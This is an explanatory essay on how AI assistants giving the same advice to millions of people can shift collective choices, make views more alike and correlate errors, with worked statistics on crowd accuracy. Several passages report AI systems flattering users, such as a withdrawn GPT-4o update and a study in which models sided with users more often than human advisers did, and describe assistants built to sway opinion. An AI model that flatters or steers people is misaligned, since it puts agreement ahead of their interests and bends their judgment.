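# When the same sound advice reaches everyone: AI advisers and undue influence at the level of society

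## How can advice be fair to each person and still be a problem for everyone together?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. Its makers then train it further to give useful and inoffensive answers. People use assistants to write emails and computer code. They also ask for advice, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom, how to word an apology, or whether to change jobs.

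Developers and researchers usually judge the safety of an AI system one answer at a time. They check whether a statement is true, whether it is toxic, and whether the assistant refused a request it should have refused. These checks can miss effects that appear only across many conversations. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that interactions which are each safe can do damage in aggregate, even when the model does what its users want and shares their values. In one of its examples, a government agency must read public comments on a planned regulation, and a person uses an AI system to send it thousands of plausible ones. Each comment is coherent and within the rules, but together they are more than the staff can handle. This is a position paper, so it argues that the risk exists but does not measure it.

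With the flooded agency, the damage is at least easy to find, because the comments pile up on someone's desk. Advice leaves no pile.

### Ten million people and one sound answer

Suppose that ten million people a year ask an assistant whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) Each person gets a sensible answer. It begins with financial security: how many months their savings would last, who else depends on their income, and what would happen to their pension. Then it covers other considerations, such as whether the new work is more interesting and whether the chance is likely to come again. Everything in the answer is true, and a careful human adviser might have written the same thing.

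Without the answer, 20% of these people would have left their jobs. With it, 18% do, so departures fall from 2 million to 1.8 million, a net drop of 200,000. If the question about savings also reassured some people that they could afford to leave, the answer changed more than 200,000 decisions, because those departures offset some of the decisions to stay.

The later stage of training may explain why everyone would get the same opening. Developers reward answers that score well on helpfulness and safety, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this narrows a model's output toward whatever seems uncontroversial and leaves it with "default framings" that users seldom question. A cautious first paragraph about money fits that description. Companies have a reason to want more varied output for scientific research, but the researchers expect that pressure to be weak in everyday conversations.

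People got slanted advice before there were AI assistants. A father might say to stay in a job for the pension, an old colleague might say the firm is going nowhere, and a friend who has just quit might recommend doing the same. The essay *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, published on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the change as the replacement of many different consultants by a handful of models. Each of the earlier advisers may have been more biased than the assistant is, but they were biased in different directions, so much of the effect cancelled out across the population. The assistant's bias can be very slight and still add up, because it affects the advice given to ten million people in the same way.

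*Framing* is the choice of which considerations a wholly true answer mentions, in what order and with what emphasis. Advice is *benign* if it is accurate, relevant and given in the person's interest, and if the person would still accept it after learning how it was produced. The job answer meets all four conditions. A user who learned that the model tends to start with money because raters liked cautious answers would probably still accept the advice and go on working out how many months their savings would last.

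The *response policy* is the rule by which an assistant answers everyone who asks a given kind of question. In the example, the rule is "start with financial security". It can be unwritten and just be how the trained model behaves. *Collective influence* is the adviser's effect on the distribution of choices in the population, as distinct from its effect on any one person. In the example, it is the drop from 20% to 18%.

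*Homogenization*, a fall in the variety of judgments, ideas or choices across people, is different, although the two often occur together. If the share who leave falls from 20% to 18%, the population becomes slightly more uniform because the majority who stay grows. A rise to 22% would involve just as many people but make the population slightly less uniform.

The *baseline* is what the answer's effect is compared with, and the size of the measured shift depends on it. "Without the answer" might mean that people think it over alone, ask a friend, or search the web. Even a web search no longer represents life before AI advice, because Google is merging its AI answers and its traditional search into one product, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. An answer without framing can't be the baseline either, because every answer has to put some consideration first.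 The security-first answer might account for a shift of four points compared with an answer that opened with career prospects, but no shift compared with a talk with an anxious parent.

In the example, 200,000 people live differently because of the order of some paragraphs, and they do not know it. This does not mean they were wrong to stay. Perhaps most of them would have run out of money within a year of leaving, though many may also have passed up work that would have suited them far better.

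### Why one conversation cannot show the effect

A reviewer could grade all ten million transcripts for accuracy, relevance and tone without finding a fault. If she compared them, she might notice that they all open the same way, which would reveal the response policy. She still would not know how the policy affected people, because the effect is the difference between what each person did and what they would have done otherwise, and a transcript records only the answer that person received.

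The people themselves are no better placed to notice the effect. Of the 8.2 million who stay, about one in 41 would have left without the answer, assuming it pushed nobody to leave. Someone in that group remembers checking their savings and finding too little, which was a real reason and their own.

What can reveal the effect is a controlled comparison. Researchers would assign people at random to two groups, give one the security-first answer and the other the baseline, and count who leaves. The trouble is the number of people this takes. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that is not there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is (the power). The standard formula for comparing two percentages then gives, for each group:

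n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) / (0.20 − 0.18)² ≈ 6,000

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the power. The middle term measures how much individual choices vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference sought. Even a sizeable experiment, with 1,000 people per group, would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the two-point shift. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. A drop of one point, from 20% to 19%, would still change 100,000 decisions a year, but detecting it would take roughly 25,000 people per group.

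Across the whole population, the same shift is far too large to be due to chance. If ten million people decide independently, chance typically changes the total number of departures by a little over a thousand. So an effect can be too small to detect in a conversation, or in most experiments a university could afford, and still be much larger than the chance variation across a society. Even then, a fall in the number of people changing jobs would not identify its cause, because interest rates and layoffs also affect that number.

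### Why this does not look like undue influence

In ordinary speech, undue influence means pressure, or an abuse of trust, that overrides a person's judgment. In a typical case, a carer keeps an elderly man away from his family and talks him into changing his will to reflect her wishes rather than his own. The law has a doctrine for such cases. The influence is wrong because of how the carer gained it.

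The job answer has none of this. It does not rush or frighten anyone, the assistant gains nothing if the user stays in the job, and the user can ask for the opposing case or end the conversation. People who stay do so for reasons they understand and would defend.

One might object that trust plays a larger role here than it seems. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* argues that two people who disagree can each move toward the other, but a user can do little to move a model, so the user does most of the adjusting. Users also know that the model has processed far more text than they ever could, which gives them a constant reason to doubt themselves. If that is right, some of the 200,000 deferred to the answer more than they weighed it. The essay offers no measurements, though, and deferring to a well-informed adviser, as patients do with doctors, is not an abuse of trust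 unless someone takes advantage of it.

So if anything is wrong in the example, it is probably how far the assistant's influence reaches, not how the assistant gained influence over any one person. Whether reach alone can make influence undue is a much harder question. The ordinary notion of undue influence helps little with it, because that notion grew out of dealings between one person and another.

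### How many people the assistants reach

Ten million people with the same question is a modest assumption. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, puts the company's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users, and ten million is less than 1% of that. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report from December that relays Bloomberg, cites OpenAI's figure of over 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, with more than 100 million paying. It also lists the company's earlier figures, starting with 100 million weekly users in November 2023.

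Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in August 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million in October 2025 (Kanchwala, *Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever*, 2026). That count excludes AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, which had also passed a billion, according to El Comercio's *Gemini, la aplicación IA de Google, cruza la barrera* (2026). Meta claimed more than a billion monthly users for Meta AI in the autumn of 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026), which repeats the Meta figure, rightly warns against ranking the companies by these numbers, because OpenAI counts users by the week and its rivals by the month. The totals, all reported by the companies themselves, also cannot simply be added, because many people use more than one assistant.

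### What a book or a broadcaster cannot do

A career guide with ten million readers and an opening chapter on savings could have the same combined effect, and so could a popular radio host. Sound advice influenced large numbers of people before AI, and some of the worry about AI assistants applies equally to bestselling books, though assistants do differ from these older sources.

Conversations with an assistant are private. When a newspaper prints something false, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note, its competitors can say so in front of the same public. There is no such forum for challenging a lean in an assistant's answers. Users do still tell each other what they notice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, after widespread reports that it had become too flattering. But a user can see flattery in a single conversation, while a habit of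 mentioning money first only becomes apparent when someone puts many conversations together.

Unlike a book, an assistant can also respond to what a user tells it. A user who mentions that her partner earns enough for two may get quite different advice. This should weaken the common lean, at least among people who say a lot about themselves, but any lean that remains may be more persuasive because the advice concerns the user's own case. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that an assistant may reinforce what each user already believes, and they consider it hard to predict whether that tendency or the pull toward a common view will be stronger.

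Assistants also reach people closer to the moment of decision. People may read a career guide months before they face a decision and half forget it, but they consult an assistant with the resignation letter open in another window. OpenAI makes this a selling point in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, where it explains why it sells advertising and writes that people come to ChatGPT "to decide what to do next".

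Finally, one update can change the adviser for everyone, whereas a publisher cannot revise the copies already on people's shelves. In August 2026, OpenAI was making a new model the default for all users of its Free and Go plans within a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. If a new default happened to open its advice with career prospects, the lean in the example would reverse for all of those users at about the same time, and few would have any reason to notice. A broadcaster can also change its line overnight, but its audience hears the change. Central updating can also be useful, as it was when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone at once.

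### Where harm could come from

A shift of 200,000 decisions is not yet a harm. In the job example, harm could arise in four ways:

- Aligned errors: if the answer gives money more weight than it deserves, people who follow it go wrong in the same direction, and their mistakes no longer cancel when a society pools its judgments.
- Too little variety of choice: a society may need some people to try risky jobs so that others can learn from the results, even if staying put is the better bet for most individuals.
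- Accumulation of small shifts: this year's two points can change what next year's users see their friends and colleagues do, and so become the starting point for a further shift.
- Control by one party: whoever sets the response policy can redirect hundreds of thousands of lives by reordering a few paragraphs, and OpenAI has claimed that people spend four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined.

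## Do different people get the same advice, and do their views become more alike?

The job example assumed that everyone who asked got an answer with the same opening, and that some of them acted on it. Either assumption could be false. If an assistant gives everyone the same answer but nobody changes their mind, the population's views stay the same. If the answers differ from person to person but all lean slightly toward caution, the population can still become more cautious. There is much more evidence about the answers than about how people respond to them, partly because asking a model the same question a thousand times costs much less than following a thousand people through a decision.

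### How alike are the answers?

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 questions with no single right answer that people had asked a chatbot, such as requests for a slogan or for ideas. They chose 100 of these and asked each of more than 70 models every question 50 times. The settings allowed considerable randomness in word choice, so the models' answers could vary.

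The researchers compared the responses using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent the meaning of a text. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For 79% of the pairs of model and question, the 50 responses had an average similarity above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases. If this holds for advice as well, a user who doubts one assistant and asks a second may not get a very independent opinion.

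It is hard to say how remarkable a similarity of 0.8 is. Responses to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer this range as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that two answers to the same question share a topic, a language and a rough length whatever they say. They went back to the original responses and picked out pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted responses into ideas.

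In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, even under a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some sameness remains after the correction. But much of the similarity the study measured came from answering the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. The share was 90% in the original study, which used a similar request. Both shares are high, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team knows how many people would do so if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three questions online, but dropped the data because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

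Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared models' output with the training data available for the same task and found the output much narrower. For example, models wrote only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception. The researchers add that the narrowing sometimes helps, because models also produce efficient code more often. Variety is no use to someone who needs a program to sort a list, but negative reviews can help a person decide whether to buy a novel.

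None of this shows that the missing answers were any good. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) address this by measuring how many of the valid answers to a question a model ever gives. In the two domains they tested, leading models often gave only a few standard answers when many were valid. This finding is the closest to benign advice, since a user who gets one of the standard answers still gets a valid one.

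### A wider range than before, but narrower than a web search

Most of these studies cover a single point in time. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, instead compared models released between late 2022 and 2025, with a web search as the baseline. They tested 27 systems on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. They used the same 200 requests for every topic, such as "write me an essay about" the topic, and collected 1.7 million responses in total.

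A language model then split the responses into about 70 million separate claims. The researchers grouped claims that mean the same thing, using software that checks whether each of two claims implies the other. Finally they calculated the diversity of the claims on each topic with a formula that ecologists use for counting species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that make point i, and D is the number of equally common points that would give the same variety. If a model makes four points equally often, D is 4. If it makes one point 85% of the time and three others 5% of the time each, D is only about 1.8, because a reader would usually see the same point.

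The best system, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 on this scale. The web search, up to 40 pages of Google results per topic, averaged 3,110. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the press release for the study, describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google. In the paper, 18.7% is how much more diverse the search is than GPT-5, which puts GPT-5 about 16% below the search. The true gap is probably larger, because the search pages covered a smaller share of what is on the web than the responses covered of what the models can say.

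Every system in the study made a narrower range of claims than the search, but the range grew from one generation to the next in every family of models except Qwen, a Chinese one. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains. Models also gave more varied answers when they could consult web pages before writing, as many assistants now do. Large models made a narrower range of claims than small ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so fall back on the same material.

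The study did not include Claude or Gemini, and its newest systems date from 2025, so the gap may have changed since. The search baseline may also overstate the diversity of what people read, because it counts everything on up to 40 pages and hardly anyone reads that many. If most people who search open only the first result, they all read the same thing too, and search would look far less diverse if researchers measured what different people take away from it. The figures show how much is within a user's reach, not how much two users differ in what they have read.

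An answer can also lean toward one choice even if it makes a wide range of claims. The answer in the job example covered how interesting the work was and how rare the chance was, and it still pushed people toward staying.

### Can the words differ while the advice stays the same?

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, looked for a lean of this kind in Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written set of principles it calls a constitution. Pourdavood used 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to matters such as religion, abortion and the role of women, choosing those on which nations disagree most. Claude answered each question five times, and Pourdavood compared its answers with the average answers of 90 nations.

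Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States ranked fourteenth, at 0.77, and Pakistan and Libya were lowest, at a little under 0.3. On most questions, Claude's answer fell outside the range of national averages. This is partly because one respondent can easily choose 10 on a ten-point scale, but a country averages 10 only if everyone chooses it. Many individuals may therefore share Claude's positions, even when those positions are outside the range of national averages.

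In the second half of the study, which is more relevant to advice, Pourdavood rewrote the survey questions as personal dilemmas. In one, a parent whose 19-year-old son has just come out as gay asks what to do, because the grandparents want the parent to tell him it is wrong. Claude received each dilemma once without a location and once for each of 12 countries, with an opening sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Nigeria". Another run of Claude then rated the position each reply implied, and a human who rated 40 of the replies agreed closely with its ratings. Naming a country changed the tone a little but did not measurably change the position for any of the 12 countries.

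So a parent in Nigeria and a parent in Sweden would get the same advice in slightly different words. Many people would want that here, so sameness is not a fault in itself. The result comes from a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and it covers two Claude models from 2025. The models were also given little context, just a single sentence about location. A parent who described the family at length might get different advice.

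One habit can also produce different advice in different places. Seth Wynes and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada found that chatbots lean toward the status quo when answering questions about climate policy. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of questions. In the first, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

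The researchers built 24 scenarios of this type and ran each with every trade-off from 1% to 100%, once with the policy as a proposal and once with it in force. This gave 4,800 questions for each of six chatbots. On average, the chatbots backed the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so they all seem to share this tendency. Two newer models from 2026 behaved the same way.

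Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that the chatbots were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course. That number is a ratio of odds, and in plain terms the rate of support roughly doubled. (The two averages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The higher figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares each scenario with its own counterpart.)

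Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, language models tend to answer "no" even when a logically equivalent wording calls for "yes". In the turbine example, "no" keeps things as they are in both versions, so this tendency would look just like a preference for the status quo, and the staffer gets the same advice in either case. The research PsyPost describes also found that models endorsed doing nothing in moral dilemmas more often than people did.

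If officials everywhere took this advice, countries with the turbine policy would keep it and countries without it would not adopt it. The texts of the answers would vary a lot, but they would all follow the same response policy, and together they would slow change in every country at once. The Waterloo team did not test whether chatbots also tell people to stay in their jobs, and its questions about recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of a tendency to favor the status quo.

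### Do people move toward the answers?

People often follow chatbots' advice, at least on questions with a right answer. Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* reports on experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania, who gave participants reasoning and knowledge questions and the option to consult a chatbot. More than half consulted it. In one experiment with 359 participants, those who did followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when the researchers had made it wrong. Following a chatbot on a puzzle is very different from changing one's mind about a career or a policy, because people have views of their own on those.

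The main evidence on opinions comes from writing assistants. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) describes an early experiment in which participants wrote about social media with the help of a model that researchers had set up to favour or oppose it. The participants' texts took on the model's stance, and so did their answers to a survey about social media afterwards.

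Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. People wrote about social and political issues while an assistant offered sentence completions that favoured one side. Their attitudes moved toward that side, even when they were warned that the assistant was biased.

These experiments show that an assistant can sway people, and the failure of the warnings suggests that awareness gives little protection. They do not show that benign advice sways people, because the researchers chose a side and built an assistant to push it. An assistant that sets out the considerations on both sides, and merely puts one of them first, would need a separate test.

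It is unclear which would have the stronger effect. Balanced advice might have less effect because readers can pick out the reasons that support what they already think, or more because it gives them no reason to be wary. If the effect is as small as the two-point shift in the job example, an experiment of this size would probably miss it.

### Do people end up closer together?

Even a clear shift in the average would not settle whether views become more alike. Suppose that people rate from 0 to 10 how wise it would be to leave their job, and that the advice amounts to a rating of a. Each person starts at x and moves a fraction w of the way toward the advice:

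x′ = (1 − w)x + wa

The average then moves by w times the distance between the advice and the old average. The spread, measured as the standard deviation, shrinks to (1 − w) times what it was. Suppose w is 0.2 and the average and the advice are both 5. The average stays at 5, but the spread falls by a fifth. An experiment that reported only the average would find no effect, even though people's views had become more alike.

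The average can also change while the spread stays the same, as when everyone moves down by one point. If people all start at 5 and only half of them take the advice, they end up further apart. In the *Science Advances* experiments, participants' views moved toward the assistant's side, which fits several of these patterns.

Most studies that do measure spread look at creative work. Doshi and Hauser (2024), also in *Science Advances*, asked people to write very short stories and gave some of them access to ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained the most. But the stories with AI ideas were also more similar to each other than the stories people wrote without help.

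This has the same structure as the worry about advice, but it concerns stories rather than judgments, and a writer can borrow a plot without changing what they believe.

Sourati and colleagues think that the effect extends to thought. In an opinion piece in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that draws on many studies, they argue that language models learn the frequent patterns in their training data, which over-represents English-speaking and wealthy populations. Further training on human ratings narrows the output again. Hundreds of millions of people then use a handful of such models to write, look for ideas and reason, and many accept a suggestion that seems good enough where they would once have worked out their own. Over time, on this account, people come to express themselves and think in more similar ways.

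The evidence is strongest for the earlier steps. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, answered questionnaires about values 1,000 times and varied much less than people do. They also report that when a model polishes people's writing, the texts become more alike and it gets harder to tell the author's age, gender or politics from them. That matters for some purposes, such as detecting early signs of Alzheimer's disease, which can show up in how someone writes. But people whose writing sounds alike may still hold different views.

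The article has less evidence that more uniform expression leads to more uniform thought. It relies on the studies of slanted writing assistants and on a comparison with memory. People who recall an event together tend to remember the details that somebody mentioned and forget the rest, and Sourati and colleagues suggest that a model which gives millions of people the same suggestions could have this effect on a global scale. That is possible, but the memory studies looked at groups of people who talked to each other, and extending their findings to millions of separate users is conjecture. The article lists the lack of long-term studies among its open questions. It also acknowledges that too much variety has drawbacks, because people need some common ground to coordinate.

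### Does personalisation bring the variety back?

An experiment that sends one sentence 50 times, with no conversation history, may badly understate the variety of advice people get, because real users type different things and assistants adapt to what each of them says.

The reply has some force, but tests of it so far are not very encouraging. Wright and colleagues used 200 different requests per topic, and the models still covered less than the web search. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five ways of asking for a more original metaphor, including one that told the model to write as a poet known for startling images. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea from 48% of classifiable responses to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas, calculated with Wright and colleagues' formula for claims, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The language became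 more varied, and the ideas perhaps became slightly more varied too. A user also has to ask for originality, or the company has to build the request into its product.

Telling a model to speak as a particular kind of person can make things worse. Sourati and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked for the immigration views of someone with impaired vision and began by mentioning that it could not see the border.

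Advice on buying a car can vary with the user and still be skewed in the same direction. The Waterloo team found that chatbots were about four times more likely to recommend an electric car to users who said they had owned one before, though the researchers call this result tentative. The chatbots also recommended electric cars more often to users from regions where many people drive them. Yet in almost every region, Wynes told Anthropocene Magazine, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people there choose them. He and his colleagues suspect that the training data lag behind the market.

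A small change to the earlier formula shows how both can be true. Let μ be the population's average view, and let the advice to each person depend on that person's starting point:

advice to person i = a + b(xᵢ − μ)

The number b measures how closely the advice follows the user. At 0 everyone gets the same advice, and at 1 the advice differs between two people by as much as their own views do. If everyone again moves a fraction w toward their advice, the spread becomes 1 − w(1 − b) times what it was. The average still moves by w(a − μ), and b does not appear in that expression at all. With w = 0.2, an average view of 5 and advice that centres on a more cautious 4, the results are:

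| How closely the advice follows the user (b) | Spread afterwards | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same advice for all) | 80% of the original | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 100% | 4.8 |
| 1.5 (advice exaggerates differences) | 110% | 4.8 |

In this model, personalisation can completely undo homogenization without reducing a common lean. It would reduce the lean only if the assistant also learned something from the user that shifted the centre of its advice, such as that most people in her position do well after leaving. The model is very simple, and real people surely differ in how far they move. But it does mean that varied answers are not enough to show that an assistant has no collective influence.

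Flattery is the extreme case of advice that follows the user's own views. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues, who put thousands of requests for personal advice to 11 models. The models sided with the user 49% more often than human advisers did. In a second stage, more than 2,400 people talked to either a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

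Advice that puts agreeing with people ahead of their interests is not benign, but it does keep their opinions from becoming more alike. If two friends fall out and each asks an assistant who was to blame, each is likely to hear that it was the other. They will then disagree at least as much as before, and both will be less likely to apologise.

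## When does shared advice make a crowd less accurate while each member becomes more accurate?

People's views can improve as they move closer together. If an assistant knows more than most of the people who ask it, they should move toward its answer, and most of them will end up nearer the truth. The difficulty comes when a society pools its members' judgments, as in elections, juries, markets and surveys. Pooling works because people make different mistakes, and shared advice leads them to make some of the same ones.

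### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose 10,000 people each estimate what percentage of those who leave a secure job for a riskier one are glad of it a year later. Some guess too high and others too low. If their errors are independent and don't tend in either direction, the errors mostly cancel in the average. When one person's typical error (the standard deviation) is σ, the average of n people's estimates has a typical error of σ/√n. If σ is 10 percentage points, the average of all 10,000 estimates is typically off by about 0.1 points.

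The statistician Francis Galton found evidence of this effect in 1907, when he reported that the median guess of a group can be more accurate than the estimates of experts. The mathematician Condorcet had proved a similar result for votes in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, that they err independently, and that each is right more than half the time. The chance that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

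Both of Condorcet's conclusions are controversial, according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, and other theorists have derived rival results in which a small group does best or a huge one can still be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that two of the assumptions, that voters are independent and that they are competent, are in basic tension. When a jury hears one well-informed witness, every juror becomes more likely to reach the right verdict, but if the witness is mistaken, the jurors will tend to be mistaken together. An AI adviser is in the same position as that witness, but many more people hear its advice.

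### How much does correlation cost?

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that tend to occur on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between two people's errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. To find the error of the average, it is easiest to work with the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If every person's error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is:

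(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

On the left, the first term comes from the n individual errors and the second from the pairs of people. On the right, the term with n in the denominator shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows, but ρσ² stays the same.

The *effective number of judges* is the number of fully independent people whose average would be as accurate as that of the actual crowd. The average of m independent people has variance σ²/m, and setting this equal to the expression above gives:

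m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For a large crowd, the equivalent number of independent judges is close to 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 people are equivalent to 99 independent judges, at 0.05 to 20, and at 0.2 to only 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

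### Ten thousand people and one good adviser

Now let all 10,000 people consult the same adviser about the job question. The adviser is much better than they are, with a typical error of 4 points where theirs is 10, and its errors have nothing to do with theirs. Each person gives it half weight, so the new estimate is midway between the person's own guess and the adviser's. For independent errors the variances add, so the typical individual error becomes:

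√(0.5² × 10² + 0.5² × 4²) = √29 ≈ 5.4

Everyone has good reason to be pleased with this, because the typical error has nearly halved. But the average of the crowd now has a typical error of:

√(0.5² × 0.1² + 0.5² × 4²) ≈ 2.0

That is twenty times what it was. The people's own errors still cancel, but all 10,000 have taken on half of the adviser's error, and this half is the same for everyone. The correlation between any two people's errors has gone from 0 to 4/29, or about 0.14, and the crowd is now worth about seven independent judges. (These are seven judges of the new, better kind. It would take about 25 of the original, unadvised people to match the crowd's new accuracy.)

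An error of 2 points may not matter much, and the crowd's average is still better than the typical member's estimate. It might matter more that the loss is hard to see. Someone who surveyed these people would find that they agreed more than before, because the spread of their estimates has fallen from 10 points to 5. If she assumed that they had formed their estimates independently, she would put the typical error of the average at 0.05 points, when it is 2 points, or 40 times as large.

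Influences other than AI advice can also have this effect. Jan Lorenz and three colleagues ran an experiment in which 144 people answered factual questions and could revise their answers after seeing other participants' responses, according to the abstract reproduced by MindBlog (2011). According to the summary in Knowledge Problem's *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, the range of answers narrowed but the average did not become more accurate. The closer agreement would have misled anyone who took it as a sign of accuracy.

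The reversal also happens with votes. Suppose that 10,000 voters are each right 60% of the time, so their majority is almost never wrong. They then get an adviser that is right 80% of the time, and each voter has a one in five chance of copying it. Every voter's accuracy rises to 64%. But when the adviser is wrong, only about 48% of the votes are correct, so the majority is wrong too. The majority is now right only 80% of the time. For voters who are right with probability p, the majority follows the adviser's mistakes once the chance of copying exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), which is one in six here.

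In the job example, nobody has much reason to rely less on the adviser for the sake of the crowd's average. The best weights depend on how accurate the two sources are, so a person who wanted only to minimise her own error would give the adviser a weight of 100/(100 + 16), or about 86%. Her typical error would fall further, to 3.7 points. If everyone did this, the crowd's error would rise to about 3.4. If the surveyor knew the adviser's answer and the weight people gave it, she could correct for this by subtracting the adviser's share from each estimate. But she is unlikely to know the weights, and people might not know them either.

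### What if people already make the same mistakes?

The example assumed that the 10,000 people started out fully independent, which is unrealistic. People read the same newspapers, went to similar schools and remember the same prominent cases. If everyone has heard about the colleague who quit and made a fortune, but nobody has heard about those who quietly came back, the whole crowd will guess too high.

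Suppose that people's errors already have a correlation of 0.2 before anyone consults the adviser. By the first formula, the average then has a typical error of about 4.5 points, since most of the cancelling that the earlier example relied on does not occur. If everyone gives half weight to the adviser, and its errors are unrelated to theirs, the crowd's error falls:

√(0.5² × 20 + 0.5² × 16) = √9 = 3.0

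The adviser might also share the crowd's bias, because its training data could easily include the same prominent success stories. In the extreme case, the adviser's error is always in the same direction as the crowd's and rises and falls with it. The crowd's error then falls only to the average of the two, (4.5 + 4)/2, or about 4.2.

| Starting point | Typical individual error | Error of the average | Effective number of judges |
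|---|---|---|---|
| Independent people | 10 → 5.4 | 0.1 → 2.0 | 10,000 → 7 |
| Correlation of 0.2, adviser errs independently | 10 → 5.4 | 4.5 → 3.0 | 5 → 3 |
| Correlation of 0.2, adviser shares the bias | 10 → 6.2 | 4.5 → 4.2 | 5 → 2 |

In the lower two rows, the effective number of judges falls even though the average becomes more accurate, because the number measures the crowd's accuracy relative to that of its members, who have improved by more than the crowd has. A small effective number therefore means that the crowd adds little to what its members know, but it is not evidence that the advice did harm.

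Shared advice helps or hurts depending on how the adviser compares with the crowd's average. It is not enough for the adviser to be better than the typical person. Write V for the variance of the crowd's average before the advice, τ² for the variance of the adviser's error and w for the weight everyone gives it. If the adviser's errors are unrelated to the crowd's, the average improves when:

(1 − w)²V + w²τ² < V, which means τ² < V(2 − w)/w

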